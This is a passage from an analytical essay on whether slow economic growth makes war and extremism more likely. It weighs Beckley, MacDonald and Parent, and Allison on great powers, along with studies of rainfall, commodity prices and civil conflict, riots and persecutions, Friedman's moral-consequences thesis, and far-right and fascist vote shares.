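Another difficulty is that a country's own aggression can lower the growth rate that qualifies it as a peaking power, because the selection rule averages growth over the decade after the boom. For imperial Russia that decade includes defeat and revolution, and for modern Russia it includes the sanctions imposed over Crimea.

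It is also hard to see why Beckley puts the Soviet Union and modern Russia among the countries that faced closing markets. Soviet trade with the West grew quickly in the 1970s, and Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012. If foreign markets were open to both countries, closing markets explain less than he suggests, and his argument depends more on regime type.

### When declining powers pull back

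MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, reached a much less alarming conclusion about states in relative decline. They found 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by share of world output and stayed lower for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of them, depending on how strictly one judges, the declining state chose to retrench, meaning it cut its foreign commitments and military spending.

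The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* covers 18 cases in which a great power fell in rank. War broke out close to the fall in only one to four of them. Over five years, declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8%, while other great powers added 2.1%. Military spending rose by 2.2% in declining powers and 8.4% in the others. Declining powers were also 26% less likely to start a dispute with another state, and those that declined fastest cut back most.

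Parent explains this restraint as self-interest. In Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, he says leaders "knew that if they started something, it would end badly for them". Parent and his co-author returned to the subject in *Twilight of the Titans*, a 2018 book with 16 cases. According to Defense One (2018), they reason that a state that keeps spending as if it were still richer risks bankruptcy and eventually losing its independence.

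The evidence that retrenchment restores a state's position is weaker. Six of the 15 states that may have retrenched regained their old rank, while none of the other three did. If the six recoveries had been distributed at random among the 18 cases, there would be a 27% chance that none of those three recovered.

A declining state's safety also depends on its rivals. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) describes Joshua Shifrinson's theory that a rising state preys less on a declining one that can still do it serious harm. If he is right, deep military cuts could invite the conflict they were supposed to avoid.

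Philip Zelikow, a historian who has worked in several American administrations, agrees with much of the argument but thinks MacDonald and Parent measure the wrong thing. Leaders react to what they believe about decline, and a ranking by GDP can miss those beliefs. It leaves out Germany's fears in 1914 and both upheavals in Mao Zedong's China. During the famine of 1958–62, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, it sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow still expects that a list three times as long, based on leaders' beliefs, would contain many examples of sensible retrenchment. Kyle Haynes had also questioned the approach in *Decline and Retrenchment*, an exchange of letters (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is an objective measure that works across countries and periods.

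The two studies mostly select different countries, so the disagreement with Beckley is smaller than it seems. A fast-growing state can slow down and still rise in the ranking, as China has. A state can also grow steadily and lose its place to one that grows faster, as Britain did. Leaders may become more cautious after their country is overtaken, whereas a disappointing slowdown may make leaders who still expect to reach the top more willing to take risks.

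Both studies include Russia around 1903, but they draw support from different periods. Beckley describes the expansion that ended in defeat by Japan. MacDonald and Parent describe how Russia then pulled back from its ambitions in East Asia, settled old quarrels with Britain and rebuilt its finances. The recovery did not make Russia safer. Its leaders had backed down in several Balkan crises, but in 1914 they felt strong enough to stand firm. Zelikow concludes that success is often more dangerous for a great power than worry about decline.

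### Allison's count of power transitions

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the main danger comes from a rising power's growth. He named this danger "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them led to war. In a survey of earlier research, Lynch and Hoffman (2020) also report that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 involved a war.

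Allison counted 12 wars in 16 cases, but great powers fought so often before 1815 that a high rate would not be surprising even for pairs whose relative strength was stable. His two cases that began after 1945, the rise of the Soviet Union and that of reunified Germany, ended without a war between the powers concerned. Nuclear weapons, alliances or chance could explain that.

Critics also question how Allison chose the cases. Richard Hanania objects to unclear definitions, omitted factors and biased selection, and thinks we can learn nothing from the count about China and the United States. Defense Priorities cites a 1991 study arguing that Athens's power was not growing at all. Holmes (2014) points out that Britain faced three rising powers around 1900: Germany, Japan and the United States. It fought only Germany, with American help, and distance may be part of the reason.

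Beckley's theory could also become self-fulfilling if American leaders conclude from it that they must confront China before it lashes out. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book in which Steve Chan warns of the same risk, that leaders who hear that power transitions cause wars may treat a rising rival as an enemy.

If Allison is even partly right, a slowdown in the rising state should make war less likely. Erik Gartzke draws this conclusion about China, arguing that "there can be no trap if there is no transition". Drezner, in *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, thinks Gartzke and Beckley can both be right, because a slowing China is less likely to overtake the United States but may take more risks to protect what it has gained. He adds that relations are least stable when all the leading powers are pessimistic. This is the strongest reason in this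 debate to worry about a global slowdown, because it depends on a shared loss of confidence instead of a shift in power.

### Has China peaked?

China's official growth rate fell by about a quarter between the 2000s and the 2010s and has fallen by about a third since then, to roughly 5% a year. Beckley's rule requires a fall of at least half, and neither drop is that large. He gets a steeper fall by comparing single years, 15% in 2007 with 6% in 2019, and arguing that official figures exaggerate growth. Some estimates based on measures such as night-time lights imply that the economy is at least a fifth smaller than the government reports.

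China's slowdown has causes that will be hard to reverse. In *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, Beckley (2025) reports that the collapse of the property market has wiped out about $18 trillion of household wealth since 2020 and that total debt exceeds 300% of GDP. He expects China's working-age population to shrink by about 240 million, or a quarter, over the next 25 years, while America's grows by 8 million.

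Whether China has peaked relative to the United States depends on the measure. China's GDP at market exchange rates fell from 76.6% of America's in 2021 to 63.8% in 2025, according to Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*. But on official figures, China's inflation-adjusted output grew about 8% more than America's over those four years. The ratio fell because prices rose much faster in the United States and the yuan lost value against the dollar. Those changes matter more for buying oil or foreign machinery than for building warships at home.

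GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* notes that forecasts of China's peak have appeared every few years for decades and have so far been wrong. Asia Society's *The Delusion of Peak China* distinguishes an economic peak from a geopolitical one, since a weaker economy can still support a more modern military and active diplomacy. It adds that Chinese and American leaders would probably not recognise a peak until years later. This is a serious problem for Beckley's theory that leaders act because they see their opportunity closing.

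### China's conduct and its leaders' expectations

During the 2010s China tripled its investment and quintupled its lending abroad, built warships faster than any country had since the Second World War, and rammed other countries' vessels in disputed waters. Beckley attributes much of this to economic insecurity and contrasts it with the "peaceful rise" policy of the boom years. In his April 2026 interview with Tufts Now, he also cited China's conduct in the Taiwan Strait and on the Indian border, and its flood of subsidised exports.

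Confidence could also explain some of this behaviour. Many observers date China's more assertive policy to 2009 and 2010, when its economy was growing by about 10% a year and the West was recovering from the financial crisis. China took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012 and announced the Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure in 2013, when growth was still close to 8%. Its military spending has not clearly risen as a share of the economy either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates it at about 2% of GDP or less throughout the slowdown.

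China's more recent conduct has been mixed. In October 2024 it agreed with India on border patrols, four years after a deadly clash there. During its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. This fits the claim that a slowing power responds forcefully to closing markets, though an equally strong power with a booming economy might have done the same. In late December 2025 it held large military exercises around Taiwan, but by late 2026 it had not gone to war over the island. Beckley predicted that the most dangerous phase would come in the 2020s, so the next few years will test his theory.

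Evidence on what Chinese leaders expect is mixed. Beckley cites internal speeches in which Xi Jinping warned party members of a Soviet-style collapse. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *A Complex Rebalancing* describes the opposite message, the slogan that the East is rising and the West is falling. Leaders have reasons to say both, since fear helps discipline the party and confidence helps win public support.

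In 2020 Xi said that China could double the size of its economy by 2035. Given official growth figures since then, doing so would still require growth of about 4.4% a year for a decade. A government that believes this expects slower growth but doesn't expect its opportunities to close suddenly. *General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers*, a Chinese text translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, argues that countries with small populations and territories struggle to stay great powers in the industrial age, which would favour China for a long time even as its population shrinks. Private records might show something different, but historians will probably have to wait decades to read them.

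### A world without rising powers

In "The Stagnant Order", Beckley extends the argument from China to the whole world. Five new great powers emerged between 1850 and 1949, but only China has since, and he thinks it may be the last. In the past, growing populations, new technology and conquest helped countries rise quickly. Populations are now ageing, productivity growth has slowed, and insurgents with cheap weapons can make an occupation very expensive. Conquest is also less profitable, since nearly 90% of company assets in advanced economies are things like software, patents and brands.

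This could remove one cause of great wars. Without fast-growing challengers, no state would soon overtake the leader, and a defeated power could not rebuild within a generation as Germany did after 1918. Beckley also draws on Mark Haas's idea of a "geriatric peace", in which governments of ageing societies spend more on pensions, have fewer young men to recruit and answer to cautious voters. The median age in the major powers was in the mid-20s before the First World War and is now over 40 in all of them except the United States, where it is just under 40. But an older population does not guarantee peace, as Russia's median age was about 40 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

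Beckley expects more trouble in the near future. Russia and China may try to seize territory while they can, poor countries may collapse under debt, and the United States may bully its allies because it no longer needs their help against a rising rival. His forecast assumes that artificial intelligence will not start a new boom. He writes that most economists expect it to add about one percentage point to annual growth, which would still roughly double the rate in advanced economies. If the gains are larger and go mainly to one or two countries, rapid power shifts could return.

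Beckley's two arguments are consistent only if the danger is temporary. A country has to rise before it can peak, so if no new powers rise, eventually none will be peaking either. But the danger could last a long time. Russia's boom ended in 2008, and its army was still fighting in Ukraine in April 2026.

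## Economic shocks, civil war and riots

Wars inside countries are far more common than wars between great powers, so researchers have much more data on them. *Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2009) uses UCDP's death thresholds and reports that a third of all countries have had a civil war since 1960, and more than half have had at least a smaller civil conflict. Poor countries have several times as many civil wars as countries in the richest quarter. It is harder to establish whether slower growth makes civil war more likely, partly because income affects violence in two opposite ways.

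### Why income can raise or lower the risk

A fall in income lowers the opportunity cost of fighting, which is the income a person gives up by fighting instead of working. A farm labourer who earns $3 a day has little reason to join a militia that pays $2. If drought or a fall in crop prices cuts the labourer's wage to $1.50, the militia pays better. But a rise in income means there is more to win by fighting, because a group that captures the government or an oil field gets more revenue from it.

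The two effects can cancel out. Blattman and Miguel cite a 2007 argument by Fearon about a state that raises all its revenue by taxing its citizens' incomes. If those incomes double, the income people give up by fighting and the value of controlling the state both double, so the amount of fighting may not change, much as in his bargaining model. Which effect is larger depends on what the country produces. Higher coffee prices raise the wages of many pickers, whereas higher oil prices bring in revenue without creating many jobs.

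A slump can also lead to war by weakening the government. With less tax revenue, it can afford fewer soldiers and its roads get worse, so rebels become harder to suppress. A lower opportunity cost of fighting would produce the same pattern, so a study that finds more conflict after a fall in income usually cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

A weak government could still try to buy peace, but Blattman and Miguel describe how both of Fearon's obstacles to a deal can arise inside a country. Rebels who get a smaller offer in a bad year may suspect the government of hiding money. And if they expect the government to recover, they may prefer to fight while it is weak. This commitment problem requires the weakness to be temporary, because rebels have less reason to hurry if the government will stay equally weak for decades.

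### Why a temporary fall can be more dangerous than a lasting one

In *Economic shocks and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) try to explain why poor countries have more civil wars and why civil wars tend to follow sudden falls in income. In their model, a low opportunity cost of fighting can explain why wars follow falls in income, but not why poor countries have more of them.

The reasoning works in a simplified version with two groups that each produce y this year. The present value of each group's future output is F. A group that attacks first wins with probability p, which is slightly more than a half, and war destroys a fraction c of this year's output. The winner takes what both groups produce from then on, and the loser gets nothing. Peace is worth y + F to each group, so attacking pays if

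2p[(1 − c)y + F] > y + F.

Suppose p is 0.51, c is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95, so that 100 a year from next year onward is worth 1,900 today.

| Each group's output | Value of peace | Value of attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every year | 2,000 | 1,989 | Peace |
| 70 this year, 100 in later years | 1,970 | 1,974 | War |
| 70 every year | 1,400 | 1,392 | Peace |

In the second row, people lose less output than usual by fighting because this year's output is low, but victory still brings control of a normal economy. In the third row, the value of winning has fallen as much as the output lost by fighting, and peace holds. A permanently poorer country is therefore no more likely to have a civil war in this model, even though its people are worse off than those who fight after a single bad year.

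Fear of the other side can start a war in milder conditions. Chassang and Padró i Miquel extend their model to groups that have only partial, private information about how bad the economy is, and find that mutual fear worsens the effect of a bad year. In the example, a group that waits while the other attacks has a 49% chance of winning. In a normal year, it should strike first if it puts the chance of an imminent attack above 22%. When output is 10% below normal, that threshold falls to 14%.

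In the model, the effect of lasting stagnation depends on whether war would end growth. Suppose both groups expect 2% growth a year. If the winner would inherit that growth, peace is worth 3,226 and attacking is worth 3,239, so growth makes the prize large enough to cause a war even in a normal year. An end to growth would then make peace more secure. If war would end growth permanently, attacking is still worth only 1,989, and it would not be worthwhile even in a year with no output. Blattman and Miguel report that Chassang and Padró i Miquel's work predicts less war when people expect growth, which is closer to the second case.

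In the second case, stagnation would not start a war by itself, but it would remove most of the protection against bad years. Once the groups expect no growth, peace is worth only 11 more than attacking in a normal year, so a one-year fall in output of about 22% is enough to start a war.

### Rainfall and war in Africa

Testing these ideas requires changes in income that war did not cause. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to identify such changes. Only 1% of cropland in the median African country is irrigated, so a dry year lowers income, and a coming war cannot affect the rain. Using data on 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, they estimated how conflict responded to the part of economic growth that rainfall could predict.

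A fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by more than 12 points, in a sample where 27% of country-years had a conflict. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 24 points, and rainfall predicted growth only weakly, which makes such estimates unreliable. Without the rainfall method, the link between growth and the next year's conflict was close to zero. Miguel and colleagues suspect that errors in African income figures hide the true effect, but concede that some of their results cast doubt on this.

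Bad shocks in the study did not have a significantly different effect from good ones. This would suggest that a drop in growth from 5% to 3% matters about as much as one from zero to −2%, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle this. Output per person in the sample fell by about 0.5% a year on average, so much of the region was stagnating or declining. But the main estimate compares good and bad years within each country, after allowing for the country's usual level of conflict and its trend, so it cannot show whether two decades without growth made conflict more common.

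The economist Antonio Ciccone challenged the result in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), pointing out that the study measured year-to-year changes in rainfall. Suppose normal rainfall is 100, one year brings 130 and the next brings 100 again. Rainfall has dropped by 23%, but farmers have had no drought. If a conflict then breaks out, the method links it to the drop in rainfall, although it could just as well be linked to the wet year before.

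Ciccone found that the original result came from wet years. Conflict was more common two years after heavy rain, but not significantly more common after low rain. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict by either measure.

In a later article, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, Ciccone (2013) showed that 10% more rain raised income by about 0.6% in the same year, and that the gain had disappeared two years later. Rainfall therefore causes the kind of temporary shock that should matter most in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. Yet he concluded that conflict in the original data was less likely after a temporary fall in income.

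In *Re-examining Economics Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Satyanath and Miguel (2011) replied that their original findings hold when they use rainfall levels to predict growth, and that Ciccone had given no theoretical reason to prefer levels. They agreed that rainfall predicted African growth less well after 2000. Miguel (2011), in *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, suggests that the link between rain and conflict may have weakened because industries other than farming grew quickly or because democracy spread.

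Ciccone's criticism of the measure is convincing, since a return to normal rainfall is not a drought. His evidence that bad years reduce conflict is less convincing, because it depends on a two-year delay that is hard to explain and disappears in the longer data. The sign of the result also depends on technical choices, such as whether to control for a conflict already under way, so African rainfall is weak evidence for either side.

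### Coffee, oil and export prices

World commodity prices offer a better test because they can separate the two effects of income. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) compared municipalities in Colombia during its civil war. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in places that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence increased more in the oil region. They found the same pattern in six other farming and resource sectors.

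An earlier draft of the study estimates that the 68% fall in the price of coffee between 1997 and 2003 led to 4% more guerrilla attacks and 6% more casualties in the average coffee-growing municipality than in places without coffee. These are modest effects for such a large fall in price. The war had begun decades earlier, so the study shows how shocks change the intensity of a war, not whether they start one.

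Using price and export data for developing countries, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found in *Economic Shocks and Conflict* that price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly.

Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, disputes this finding. The paper reanalyzes Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and attributes their result to how they averaged prices. They gave each commodity a weight that changed with its share of the country's exports. If unrest before a war disrupts the coffee harvest, coffee counts for less in the average, so the average can move even if no world price has changed.

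With fixed weights, Ciccone found that higher farm prices made civil war less likely. A typical rise in prices over three years (one standard deviation) reduced the usual risk of a new war by about 30%, and by about 60% in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. The result is not secure, because an index based only on each country's main farm export showed no significant effect for the whole sample and period. But fixed weights isolate price changes better, so the finding weakens the case that shocks only affect wars already under way.

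*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) reviews 46 studies, selected from more than 3,300 records, that relied on price changes outside the control of the places studied. Commodity prices had no effect on conflict on average, because the effects of different goods offset one another. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig by hand increased it.

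Blair and colleagues found that results varied widely among the farming studies. When they allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, the average effect of farm prices shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.165). Some of the exceptions have plausible explanations. In one study, higher banana prices increased violence only where the fruit grew on large plantations, which need less labour than small farms.

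Most of this evidence suggests that falling farm incomes make civil conflict more likely in poor countries. It also comes closer to lasting stagnation than the rainfall studies do, because changes in commodity prices tend to persist, as Ciccone notes. If a persistent fall in farm prices raises the risk of conflict, the prize for fighting does not always shrink as much as wages do. But these studies follow conflict for only a few years after a price change, and a collapse in coffee growers' incomes is a decline rather than a halt in growth.

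### When shocks turn violent

Most economic shocks do not lead to war, and politics seems to explain much of why some do. Besley and Persson's *The Logic of Political Violence* compared different years within the same countries and found that shocks affecting wages and foreign aid were associated with repression and civil war only where political institutions were not cohesive. Cohesive institutions oblige whoever is in power to share public money with other groups, so an opposition group has less to fear from being out of power and less reason to seize it.

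*A Conditional Model of Local Income Shock and Civil Conflict*, a worldwide study of ethnic groups, finds that a loss of income leads to violence mainly when people can connect it to a grievance they already share. The effect was strongest among groups that had recently lost political status, especially in poor farming areas. Losing status had less effect when the economy had not worsened.

Miguel and colleagues, by contrast, found that shocks were no less likely to lead to conflict in Africa's more democratic countries. But democracies made up only 15% of their sample, and a country can hold elections without obliging the winners to share. The three results are compatible if limits on what the government can take protect a country and elections alone do not.

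### Riots and persecution

Riots do not require an army or a plan to capture the state, so a slump might cause riots more easily than civil war. Anjali Bohlken and Ernest Sergenti (2010) studied Hindu–Muslim riots in 15 Indian states between 1982 and 1995. An extra percentage point of growth reduced the expected number of riots by more than 5%. If the same relationship held for larger changes in growth, the expected number of riots would rise by about 30% in a state whose growth fell from 5% to zero.

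This is some of the most direct evidence that slower growth, without a decline, leads to violence between groups. A state's wealth made no clear difference. But the estimate mostly reflects years in which a state grew more slowly than usual, so riots might return to their normal level once people got used to slow growth. Indian politicians have also sometimes encouraged riots to win votes, and a bad year may have made that easier.

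Robert Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama (2017) collected records of 1,366 persecutions of Jews, including expulsions and mob attacks, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Over a typical five years, a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of persecution. After five years in which the growing season was about a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%. Cold harmed people by ruining harvests, as it did with wars in the same centuries.

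The effect was strongest where the soil was poor and the state was weak. Rulers often protected Jewish communities because those communities paid heavy taxes, but a weak ruler might give in to a mob or be unable to stop it. The link weakened in later centuries as states grew stronger and grain markets became better connected, so a local harvest failure did less harm. Europe's economies grew very slowly for most of that time, which suggests that societies can reduce this kind of violence without rapid growth.

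Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2020) tested whether scapegoating, in which people blame a minority for whatever goes wrong, explains pogroms, the mob attacks on Jews, in the western Russian Empire between 1800 and 1927. Pogroms broke out when an economic shock coincided with political turmoil, as after the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881 and during the revolution of 1905. Crop failures alone did not set them off. The attacks were also concentrated where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. This counts against scapegoating, because the work Jews did should not have mattered to people who only wanted somebody to blame.

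The researchers' explanation resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a bad year, a lender normally let peasants delay repayment because their future business was worth more than the debt. Suppose a peasant owes 10 and brings the lender 1 a year. If the relationship has a 95% chance of surviving each year, its future value is 19, so the lender can wait. If turmoil lowers the chance to 80%, that value falls to 4, and the lender demands repayment when the peasant is least able to pay.

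Growth matters less than turmoil in this example. If the peasant's business grew by 2% a year, the relationship would be worth about 31 in stable times. An end to growth would reduce that to 19, which is still well above the debt. Stagnation would break such relationships only where they were already fragile.

Later research has weakened the best-known evidence for scapegoating in a richer country. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that lynchings in the American South rose when cotton prices fell. Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich (1998) showed that the relationship weakened once the data included the later years of the Great Depression, when lynchings did not surge. They also found no link between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

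### From sudden shocks to slow growth in rich countries

The evidence on civil war comes almost entirely from poor countries. The countries in the studies that Blair and colleagues reviewed were on average 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole and two-thirds more prone to conflict. Miguel and colleagues could not apply their method to industrialised countries because rainfall does not reliably predict growth there.

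Slower growth in a rich country is also a different kind of shock from a collapse in crop prices. Colombian coffee growers saw the price of their crop fall 68% in six years. A worker in a rich country whose pay stops growing at 2% a year earns about 11% less than expected after six years, but is no poorer than before. That worker probably also has unemployment insurance, and would give up far more than a day labourer's wage by joining an armed group. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008 and had strikes and riots, but no armed rebellion.

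Rich democracies can have armed conflicts. The conflict in Northern Ireland began in the late 1960s, after a decade of growth, and arose from discrimination against Catholics and a dispute over which state the territory should belong to. A slowdown might aggravate such a conflict, but the research on price shocks cannot show by how much.

Lasting stagnation would probably do more harm in poor countries, because it would keep them at the income level where civil wars are most common. This assumes that higher incomes themselves make countries safer, which is disputed. Simeon Djankov and Marta Reynal-Querol (2010) found that the link between poverty and civil war disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history. If they are right, growth alone would not make these countries peaceful, and an end to growth would reduce their security less than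 the comparison of rich and poor countries suggests.

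## Slow growth, extremism and intolerance in democracies

A worker in a rich country whose pay stops rising may well vote for a different party or come to resent newcomers, but is unlikely to join a militia. Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist, argued in a 2005 book that such changes in voting and attitudes can endanger a democracy, however rich. He summarised the argument in a talk that October, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (Friedman and Myers 2005).

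### Friedman's thesis

Friedman starts from the premise that people judge their lives by comparing themselves with their own past, their parents and the people around them. Growth can let nearly everyone live better than their parents did, but it can't let everyone live better than their neighbours. Friedman argues that when most people are living better than they used to, they care less about rank and more readily accept immigrants, give minorities a chance and help the poor. When their incomes stall, they can get ahead only by outranking someone else, and other people's progress starts to look like a threat.

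In this argument, growth matters more than the level of income because people measure their progress against the past. Poor countries can therefore become democratic before they become rich, and no level of wealth protects a country from the effects of stagnation.

Friedman is writing about long-term growth rather than recessions, because he thinks people look back ten or fifteen years, or a whole generation, to judge whether they are better off. After 15 years of 2% growth, an income is 35% higher. If it instead falls 3% in the last of those years, it is still 28% higher than at the start.

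He also means the incomes of typical households, which can stand still while the average rises. Suppose five households earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150. If the richest gains 6, total income grows by 2%, but the other four gain nothing. Friedman thought the United States was in this position in 2005. The economy was fairly strong, but by his account the income of the median, or middle, household had fallen for five years in a row.

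### The American record

Friedman's main evidence is the history of the United States since the Civil War. In the talk he concentrated on attitudes to immigrants.

| Period | Were most Americans getting ahead? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s and 1890s | No | Agitation against immigrants |
| 1900 to the First World War | Yes | A welcome for immigrants, with public high schools to "Americanise" them |
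| 1920s | No | Quotas that discriminated against southern and eastern Europeans |
| 1930s | No | More generosity and tolerance, and stronger institutions |
| 1960s | Yes | An end to the quotas |
| 1973 to the early 1990s | No | New agitation against immigrants |
| Late 1990s | Yes | Little support for Pat Buchanan, who ran for president against immigration in 2000 |

Six of the seven periods fit. If each had an even chance of fitting, at least six would fit about 6% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive. But Friedman chose both the periods and the events, and some of his choices are debatable. American output grew quickly in the 1920s, although farmers did badly. Congress passed the first immigration quotas in May 1921, during a sharp recession that was over by the end of that summer. The quotas look more like a reaction to a slump and the recent war than to a decade of stagnation.

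Friedman calls the 1930s the outstanding exception to his theory. Americans knew they were not getting ahead, yet the country built much of its modern safety net. Ann Crittenden, who was broadly persuaded by the book, counted this among its "glaring exceptions" in The American Prospect. Perhaps so many people lost their jobs that few could blame their ruin on a neighbour's success. But if mild stagnation makes people meaner and a deep depression makes them kinder, the theory has to explain how deep a slump must be before the effect reverses, and why Germans reacted differently to the same depression.

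Some kinds of tolerance also grew during periods of slow growth. According to Gallup, approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose from 36% in 1978 to 48% in 1991. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 35% in 1999 to 60% in 2015, when the median income was hardly growing. Attitudes are also a poor guide to violence. The worst American riots of the postwar decades broke out between 1965 and 1968, after 20 years of rapid growth in typical incomes.

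Reviewers of *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* also objected to how Friedman defines moral progress. Peter J. Hill (2006) complained that the book treats more redistribution and affirmative action as progress, and the 1996 welfare reform as a step back, even though the reformers wanted to remove obstacles to work and stable families. The book also leaves out honesty and personal integrity, and does not count reducing poverty as a moral gain. Wilkinson thought that Friedman drifts from a broad idea of moral progress to a narrow American one, so that readers end up arguing about whether his examples count for or against him. The objection is stronger for welfare policy than for discriminatory quotas, which few people today would call progress.

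A questioner at the talk pointed out that Gujarat combined very fast growth with intense hostility to Muslims, while Bihar, one of India's poorest states, had almost no religious discrimination. Friedman replied that nobody would expect economics to be the only influence, that wars have often halted reform, and that he tries to learn from exceptions instead of dismissing them. His reply is reasonable, but testing a theory that allows for war, tradition and accident requires more cases than one country's history can supply.

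### A forecast about China

Friedman's argument can also be checked against a forecast he made in 2005. He said that if China kept up the growth of the previous 25 years, political liberalisation would begin "within our lifetimes". On official figures, output per person roughly quadrupled between 2005 and 2025, and large majorities of Chinese told pollsters that they lived better than their parents had. Yet the government became more repressive. It began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang on a huge scale in 2017, abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020.

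In Friedman's defence, his deadline has not passed, and China's growth has slowed. But repression was already tightening around 2013, when growth was still rapid, and people can feel they are getting ahead when growth is much less than 10% a year. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, after long booms, so growth may help, but China's record so far suggests that it is not enough.

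### Growth and support for the far right

*Growth and Extremism* (Brueckner and Gruener, 2016) tested whether growth affected support for extremist parties in 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002. Surveys asked roughly 1,000 people in each country, twice a year, which party they would vote for. On average, 1.6% named a far-right party. When growth in output per person over the previous two quarters was one percentage point lower, that share was about 0.14 percentage points higher, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them at once. The level of income made no clear difference, as Friedman would expect. Growth had no systematic effect on support for the far left.

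At that rate, a fall in growth from 2% to zero would raise far-right support from 1.6% to about 1.9%. The effect was much larger in the half of the countries with more equal incomes, at nearly a full percentage point for each point of growth in one estimate, and mostly insignificant in the other half. Average growth over two or five years also mattered, so the result does not depend only on short recessions.

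Brueckner and Gruener checked whether falling output had a stronger effect than slow growth. The slope was −0.17 when output was shrinking and −0.11 when it was growing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that slower growth matters even without a decline, and is better evidence for that than the Jinan experiment. However, it concerns survey answers rather than attacks on a rival.

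Extremism might also slow growth by frightening investors. To deal with this, Brueckner and Gruener used changes in the world oil price, which do most harm to growth in countries that import a lot of oil. The part of growth that oil prices predicted had a similar effect. Rao, Raschky and Tombazos (2018), in *Political extremism and economic activity*, used world mineral prices in the same way and found that small changes in output per person had a large effect on the far-right vote.

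It is less clear why disappointed voters choose extremists over the moderate opposition, a question Brueckner and Gruener raise about Friedman's account. In their own model, an extremist party offers most people a gain now by taking from a minority, but nobody can be sure who will be in the next minority.

Suppose a voter under a moderate government earns 100 now and, without growth, will earn 100 in 20 years. An extremist government would raise the voter's income by 30% now, but later there would be a 60% chance of income 30% higher than under the moderates and a 40% chance of no income at all. The voter's expected total income is 208 under the extremists and 200 under the moderates, so the voter backs the extremists. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the later income under the moderates rises to 149. The expected total is then 246 under the extremists and 249 under the moderates, so the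 voter backs the moderates.

This would explain why growth does not affect the far left, since everybody knows that a communist party would take from the rich. The mechanism resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in both, growth stops helping if extra income loses value fast enough. Brueckner and Gruener nevertheless present their results as support for Friedman in a column for VoxEU.

### Fascist votes between the wars

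Much of the fear that slumps lead to extremism comes from Germany in the 1930s. To see whether other countries reacted similarly, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*. Growth over the previous year had no consistent effect on the fascist vote, but growth over three years did. Where fascist parties existed, three-year growth that was 12.65 percentage points lower was associated with a fascist vote about 1.75 points higher. On that estimate, three years of zero growth instead of 2% a year would add less than one point to the fascist vote.

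Even Germany's slump was not deep enough to explain the far right's rise there. Three-year growth fell from +18% in 1928 to −16% in 1932, which corresponds to a predicted gain of 4.7 points for the far right. The actual gain was about 40 points, or 19 if two older nationalist parties are counted as extremist from the start. Using the estimate for countries that had not been democracies before 1914 raises the predicted gain to 7.8 points.

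In countries that had been democratic before 1914, growth made little difference to the fascist vote, which rose by less than 1.5 percentage points on average after 1929. The United States and Canada had two of the deepest depressions in the world, but fascist parties won almost no votes in either. A long parliamentary history did not fully protect Belgium, where fascist parties went from nothing to 18.6% of the vote in 1936, though the largest of them lost most of its support three years later.

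Military defeat mattered as well. Even excluding Germany, the fascist vote rose by more than 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. Communist parties did not gain from poor growth. De Bromhead and colleagues partly attribute this to Moscow's instruction to treat social democrats as the main enemy, which ruled out alliances on the left.

### Austerity and the Nazi vote

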